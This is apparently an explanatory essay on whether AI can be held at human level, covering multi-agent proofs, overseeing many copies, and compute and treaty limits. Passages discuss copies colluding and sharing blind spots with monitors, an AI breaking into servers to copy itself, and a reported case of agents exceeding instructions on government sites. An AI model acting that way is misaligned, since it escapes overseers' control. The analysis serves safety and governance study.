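Readers of *Superintelligence 5* disagreed about how much science gains from extra scientists. One estimated that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists grew by about as much. This reader blamed poor organisation, saying that scientists can't read or recognise most of each other's work. Another, who had done experiments on graphene, thought the easy discoveries had run out and doubted science would keep its pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

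If organisation is what slows science down, copies may have an advantage over people. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator can deal directly with every agent instead of going through layers of managers. But copies would face the same difficulty as people if the problems themselves have become harder.

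### Ten thousand agents and a famous problem

The most impressive result so far from agents working together is a mathematical proof from September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, a smooth force acts on it, and its total energy stays finite.

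A group of about 10,000 agents running at once found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to put it into a form that proof-checking software could verify. OpenAI's staff had given different groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem, about the Euler equations for fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and used OpenAI's coding agent to pass the best ideas between groups.

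The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, equal to about 1,800 worker-years of output at the rate assumed earlier. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens a second. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes a cost estimate of several million dollars from Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI.

The result shows that agents can divide up a hard, open-ended problem and combine their findings, which the Towers of Hanoi task didn't test. But it isn't a test of a capped system, because the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra and nobody has shown that it was at or below human level in mathematics. OpenAI also didn't report what a single agent could have done with the same number of tokens, so it's hard to tell how much of the result came from using many agents rather than from the model's own ability.

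Credit for the work is in dispute. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced AI-assisted results that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained on closely related problems. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says it started its own work after hearing a rumor that turned out to be about theirs, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models, but it thinks this is unlikely. Buckmaster has suggested that OpenAI may have benefited from the pair's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the dispute raises the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished discoveries.

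Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which builds a flow from infinitely many layers, each well behaved on its own. So the agents didn't have to invent the whole approach. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a controversial loophole. The loophole matters much less for judging what the agents were able to do than for awarding the prize.

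### Assumptions borrowed from people

The premise that people can oversee an equal comes from experience with other people, who have several limits that copies lack.

It takes about twenty years to raise and train a human expert, but an operator can start another copy of a model in minutes. According to Karnofsky, running only a few copies wouldn't remove the risk if plenty of computing power were available elsewhere. One system that broke into enough servers could copy itself, earn money and rent more servers. A limit on the number of copies would then have to stop the system, as well as its owner, from making more.

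People also think at roughly the same speed, so a manager who leaves on Friday evening can expect a project to be in much the same state on Monday. A copy running continuously at 20 times human speed would do 1,200 hours of work over a 60-hour weekend, more than half a person's working year. Steps that involve experiments or other people would take as long as before, so the copy's speed is less of a problem in a laboratory than in software.

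People's mistakes are partly independent, but copies of one system could all make the same mistake at once. Suppose 10,000 workers each have a 0.1% chance of misreading a rule in a way that does serious harm. If their errors are independent, about ten will misread it, which an organisation can cope with. If the workers are copies with exactly the same blind spot, the expected number is still ten, but there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 will misread the rule and a 99.9% chance that none will.

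Shared errors also weaken supervision. If a model introduces a security flaw because it doesn't recognise the flaw as dangerous, a copy that reviews the code may well approve it for the same reason, and review by ten more copies would then add little.

Human conspiracies are difficult partly because people have different loyalties. If 100 people join a plot and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 99.4%. The same arithmetic helps copies solve hard problems, but it would not apply to a plot among 100 copies that all reasoned in the same way. If one stayed silent, the rest probably would too, and the chance of a report would be close to 5%. Tomašev and colleagues note that using copies of one model reduces disagreement over goals within a group. That makes the group more efficient, but it also makes members less likely to object to what the others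 are doing.

Still, copies won't necessarily side with each other. Their outputs are partly random, and operators can give them different instructions, such as to watch for misconduct. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that collusion is fragile and that people can easily disrupt it, even among superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Similarity can also help overseers, because a fault they find in one copy is probably present in all of them, and they can correct all the copies together. Examining one employee reveals far less about the rest of a workforce.

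Finally, a human overseer can usually keep up with human workers, but not with AI agents that produce this much text. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 3,250 years to read the 130 billion tokens from the Navier–Stokes project. OpenAI says it monitored the agents, but people can't have read more than a tiny part of that output. Other AI systems have to do most of the monitoring at this scale, and if they are copies of the same model, they may share its blind spots.

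People didn't need to read it all to trust the proof, because software checked the reasoning and mathematicians only had to confirm that the formal statement matched the original problem. A group of copies is therefore much easier to oversee when people care only about a result that software can check. But the check doesn't reveal whether the agents did something else along the way, such as breaking into a server to get more computing power.

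### Building from limited parts

Some researchers see combining many AI systems as a way to make AI safer. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which each system performs a limited task, such as translation or engineering design, and together they can do almost anything. People would get superintelligent services without building a single superintelligent agent that pursued its own goals. One service would be to develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any one system rewriting itself.

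Drexler would limit what each part is for, rather than keep the whole system at human level. He thinks people could guide and monitor the work without slowing basic research. He also warns that the services could help bad actors or make it easier to build dangerous agents, and he calls for more research on how to stop a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

Aguirre, who does want a cap, makes a similar proposal in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*. He would combine AI and ordinary software into systems that people can monitor. No component would be close to AGI, but the whole system could be very general and very capable. The components would have to communicate in ways people can understand, even if other ways were more efficient. Aguirre admits this could take more engineering than training one large model, but he thinks limits on computation would make it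 the more practical choice.

By his definitions, such a system would have generality and high intelligence, two of the three properties he considers most dangerous in combination. Its safety would depend on limiting the third, autonomy, by having people make the important decisions. That would become harder if owners found that the system worked faster without human involvement.

Meyerson and colleagues' system is an extreme version of this idea. Each copy sees one position of a puzzle and returns one move, so it has almost no information about the larger project and little chance to interfere with it. The researchers argue that small steps would make agents easier to audit and collusion harder, and that small models could do most of the work. This design does little to stop misuse, though, because each step of a harmful project can look innocent.

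Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents below the level of AGI might together be able to do everything a person can, without anyone designing the combination. They call this possibility "patchwork AGI". They give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One agent divides up the work, another searches for news, another extracts figures from company documents, and another runs the calculations.

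This example is less impressive than it was in 2025, because a single agent with the right tools can now write such a report. The example also doesn't show that general intelligence would emerge from a network. But the process it illustrates is plausible, since companies are adopting common standards that let agents find and use each other's skills. Agents might also buy skills from each other. A better coordinating program could suddenly make the existing agents much more capable as a group. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

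No test of a single model would detect this. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which presents a design for governing economies of AI agents, proposes monitoring single agents and pairs. That wouldn't reveal a larger cluster whose members each behaved normally.

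Drexler, Aguirre, and Tomašev and colleagues agree that limited parts can make a very capable system. Whether that system is safe depends largely on who controls the connections between its parts. A company that designs the whole system can decide which parts may communicate and can record what they exchange. In an open market, customers can connect agents from different companies in ways that none of those companies tested. Tomašev and colleagues would put such a market in a controlled environment, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, and have people approve actions that affect anything outside it. This would confine the agents rather than cap their capabilities, and it would give up much of what makes an open market useful.

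### Limiting the group

The computation a group uses depends on four quantities:

$$\text{operations} \approx 2N \times n \times r \times t,$$

where $n$ is the number of copies, $r$ is the number of tokens each writes per second, and $t$ is how long they run in seconds. $N$, as before, is the number of parameters used for each token.

A limit on only the number of copies would be easy to get around. A thousand copies each writing 410 tokens a second would produce as much text as OpenAI's 10,000 copies did at 41 each, if the hardware could run them that fast. A single copy can also work on many tasks in turn, so a regulator would have to define what counts as one copy.

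A speed limit would give people more time to notice a problem and respond. It would also slow work that a group can't divide, which a limit on the number of copies wouldn't do. But an operator could make up for much of the lost speed by running more copies, and ordinary users would wait longer for answers.

Restricting communication would make it harder for copies to divide up a project or plan together. It would do nothing about repeated attempts, since the 250 attempts in Brown and colleagues' experiment had no contact with each other. The restriction would also have to be strict, because the Navier–Stokes agents averaged only about three messages an hour each and wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent. Requiring messages to be readable by people, as Aguirre proposes, would interfere less with the copies' work than limiting the number of messages, and would help monitors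 more.

Total inference compute, the computation spent running models, is the best single measure because it covers the number of copies, their speed and how long they run. Aguirre wants to cap it as well as training compute. But a limit on a whole company would mostly restrict ordinary customers, who may ask millions of unrelated questions a day. A limit on each project would target the danger more directly, although someone could split a project among several accounts, or run it on their own chips if nobody enforced the limit there. Operators could also switch to a smaller model, which generates more tokens for the same computation, and for some tasks many attempts by a small model work better than a few by a large one.

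A regulator would also have to decide whether the group as a whole should be no more capable than a person, a team or a large company. A limit of 100 worker-years per project, or 7.2 billion tokens at the rate assumed earlier, would have stopped the Navier–Stokes effort after about five hours. If the roughly 100 agents that solved the Euler problem wrote at the same speed as the later group, they used only about ten worker-years and would have finished within the limit.

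## Whether a cap can hold when others may exceed it

A company that caps its own models has no say over anyone else's. In the AI Futures Project's example, three companies each run a 1% risk of disaster a month, and the total reaches 40% after 17 months. If one of them stopped work completely and the other two carried on as before, the total would still reach

$$1 - 0.99^{2 \times 17} \approx 0.29.$$

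If only one company accepted a cap, most of the danger would remain, and the other companies might speed up to win its customers.

### Too weak to stop anyone else

Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that building a weak, safe system doesn't solve the problem, because other developers will later be able to build a stronger one, and one of them will. A developer who wanted AI to prevent this would need it to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips most AI runs on. He doubted that a safe system could perform any such act, because a system able to destroy every GPU against the owners' wishes would itself be extremely dangerous.

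Let $s$ be the highest capability at which a system is safe, and $k$ the lowest at which it could stop all other developers. Yudkowsky claims that $s < k$. This is very plausible for a system capped at human level, since no single person could stop every AI company in the world. A huge number of copies might manage it, but the group would be as alarming as one very capable system.

However, supporters of a cap don't have to give this job to an AI. Governments already control dangerous technologies by inspecting factories, restricting exports and prosecuting offenders, and they could agree to control AI in the same way. Yudkowsky himself supports such an agreement. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, includes MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a response to people, including members of Congress, who had asked what legislation would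 help. His argument therefore shows that a capped system can't replace an agreement, but it doesn't show that a cap is useless once an agreement exists.

### Theft, release and copying

A developer can get a model above the cap without training one, because finished models are easy to copy. A thief with a one-gigabit connection could download the 1,000 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model in a little over two hours, and could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. If the original developer had only suppressed a dangerous ability, a little retraining would probably restore it. The thief could also add reinforcement learning that the developer had deliberately left out.

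An open-weight release has the same effects, but for everyone at once, and nobody can reverse it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a ban on new training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. They note that DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times. Both are open-weight models, so people would still have copies after a ban took effect.

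Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, not its parameters. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so a billion tokens would cost $50,000. A seller can hide the model's reasoning and close accounts that collect answers in bulk, but customers still have to see the answers they pay for. Distillation also weakens a limit on training compute, because a regulator who counted only the operations used to train the distilled model would miss the much larger number used to train the stronger one.

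### What stopping alone cost OpenAI

OpenAI has some experience of pausing while its competitors continue. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes the company's halt to training in September, its second in three months. The halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one case, agents found keys that developers use to reach Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had more safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

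OpenAI had resumed training by 23 October, four weeks later, after tightening its security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These measures changed the models' surroundings but not how capable they could become, so the pause wasn't a capability cap.

The phrase "a real competitive cost", which Constantin quotes from OpenAI, doesn't indicate how much this pause hurt the company's competitive position. OpenAI had a reason to stress the harm, because it was arguing for shared rules, but the claim is believable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A four-week pause would use up about 15% of a lead that size, and OpenAI's lead over its American rivals, where it has one, is probably shorter.

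### Whether national limits hand the lead to rivals

A government could put all its companies under the same limit, which would remove their disadvantage against domestic rivals but not foreign ones. Condon reports that President Trump rejected this in September. He said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that people who wanted it to were trying to stop the country's progress because it was ahead of China.

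The AI Futures Project replies that limits on American companies would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable American models to distil from, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

A simple model shows how both sides could be right. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries advance at the same speed. The United States then stops. For the first six months China can still copy what American companies have already built, so it advances as quickly as before. After that it has nothing left to copy and advances only as fast as it can on its own. The table shows where each country would be after two years, in months of progress beyond the American starting point.

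| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody stops | 24 | 18 |
| US stops; China goes half as fast without copying | 0 | 9 |
| US stops; China goes just as fast without copying | 0 | 18 |

The United States loses its lead in both cases where it stops. But if China depends heavily on copying, the most advanced AI anywhere is at 9 months instead of 24. That result might be welcome to someone who mainly fears losing control of AI, but not to someone who mainly fears Chinese power. It is hard to say how much China depends on copying, because thieves hide what they take and companies rarely disclose whose outputs they trained on.

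Short of a total stop, the United States could slow down for less time than its lead lasts and still be ahead at the end. That would gain time but couldn't maintain a cap, because other countries would eventually catch up with one that limited itself permanently.

### Computing power as something to inspect

To limit every developer, governments need something they can check. Algorithms are easy to hide, but the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that computing power is measurable and that only a small number of companies have enough of it. Chip production also depends on a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty says that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines TSMC uses.

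Most detailed schemes therefore involve chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limits that companies could adopt now, while Aguirre and MIRI want governments to impose much broader ones. American lawmakers have also drafted the SAFE AI Act (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026).

| Scheme | What it limits | Who checks | What could escape |
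| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larsen and Dean | The share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable | An independent auditor | Mislabelled work, companies that don't take part |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | How fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers abroad |
| Aguirre | Total computation for training and for running models | Regulators, with help from security features in chips | Older chips, more efficient algorithms |
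| MIRI | Training runs, chips and AI research | International inspectors and national intelligence services | Secret sites, small clusters, models already released |

### Audited shares of computing power

Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, a company first logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. It then sorts the jobs by purpose, using both AI and human reviewers, and publishes the totals for an auditor to verify. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.

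In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. After reallocation, capabilities research gets 19% and customers get 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% limit on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say they aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal, and that a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want people to use the year to set up something more durable, and MIRI's treaty is one of their two suggestions.

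A limit on a share can't hold AI at a fixed level, because the total keeps growing. Cutting capabilities work from 64% to 15% reduces it by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, capabilities work would be back to its original amount after

$$\log_2\frac{64}{15} \approx 2.1 \text{ years},$$

and better algorithms would make each operation count for more in the meantime. To hold AI at one level, a regulator would have to keep lowering the share.

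The audits may turn out to be more useful than the 15% limit. Larsen and Dean point out that almost any restriction fails if a company can ignore it on some of its chips and hide or misreport what those chips are doing. Verified records would make that harder and let a company prove to its competitors that it had slowed down.

### A legal limit on growth

The SAFE AI Act would give the US government power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the government block dangerous models, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Transformer reports that in early December 2026 the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would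 begin in July 2028, six months after the end of the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain.

A speed limit doesn't cap capability, and neither does Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. The power to block dangerous models could work more like a fixed cap if the government used it to block every model above a certain capability level, but it would apply only to developers within reach of American law. Another bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a stronger model and using it internally to do AI research.

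### Limits built into chips

Aguirre wants hard caps on computation, enforced by law and by security features in AI chips similar to those in modern phones. A chip might refuse to work as part of a large cluster without a valid licence. He would also hold developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence, so they would have to pay even if they hadn't been careless. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from this liability, which would give developers a financial reason to stay below the limit.

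Scher and colleagues doubt that such chips would be enough on their own. Methods for checking a chip remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by not installing updates. Inspectors would first need to find the chips, including the many already in use, which lack these features.

Aguirre's limits could support a lasting cap if they applied in every country with enough chips to exceed them, and if regulators lowered them as algorithms improved. If either condition were not met, these limits, too, would only delay systems that exceed the cap.

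### An international agreement

MIRI's treaty is designed to last for decades if necessary. The United States and China would run it together and try to bring in everyone else. It sets three thresholds:

- Above $10^{22}$ operations, a training run needs approval and monitoring.
- Further training of an existing model can't exceed $10^{23}$.
- No training run can exceed $10^{24}$, which is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 took.

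Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. An H100 can do at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half that speed, would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but take around four years to reach $10^{24}$ operations. A group that stayed just under the chip limit could therefore break the rules only very slowly.

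Better algorithms would remove this protection. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of today's 16 in about two and a half years, and home computers would eventually be powerful enough to matter. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

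Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a model or only running one. Reinforcement learning makes this hard because the model generates many attempts during training, which looks much like answering customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers could probably get around current proposals for checking that servers only run models. Its author thinks harsher measures could probably gain at least a year if governments took them early enough.

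Part of the plan may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone trained a system that could do much of AI research, because once such a system existed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. OpenAI's agents already work more hours than its researchers do, and a ban on new training wouldn't stop them, so an updated plan would probably need something like Aguirre's limit on running models.

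A lasting cap would require intrusive monitoring and enforcement. If sanctions failed, the treaty would allow members to launch cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever objected that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. They think a race is worse, because it could leave the most powerful technology in the hands of ten people or fewer.

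Of these schemes, MIRI's comes closest to supporting a fixed cap, because it covers algorithms as well as chips and aims to include every country. It would still depend on the United States and China continuing to want it. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, and during that time the others could try to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. A government that broke the agreement would still have its chips, and might build a superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Scher and colleagues considered having countries dismantle the chips and the factories that make them, after which rebuilding might take a decade or more. They decided against it so that people could keep using the AI they have now.
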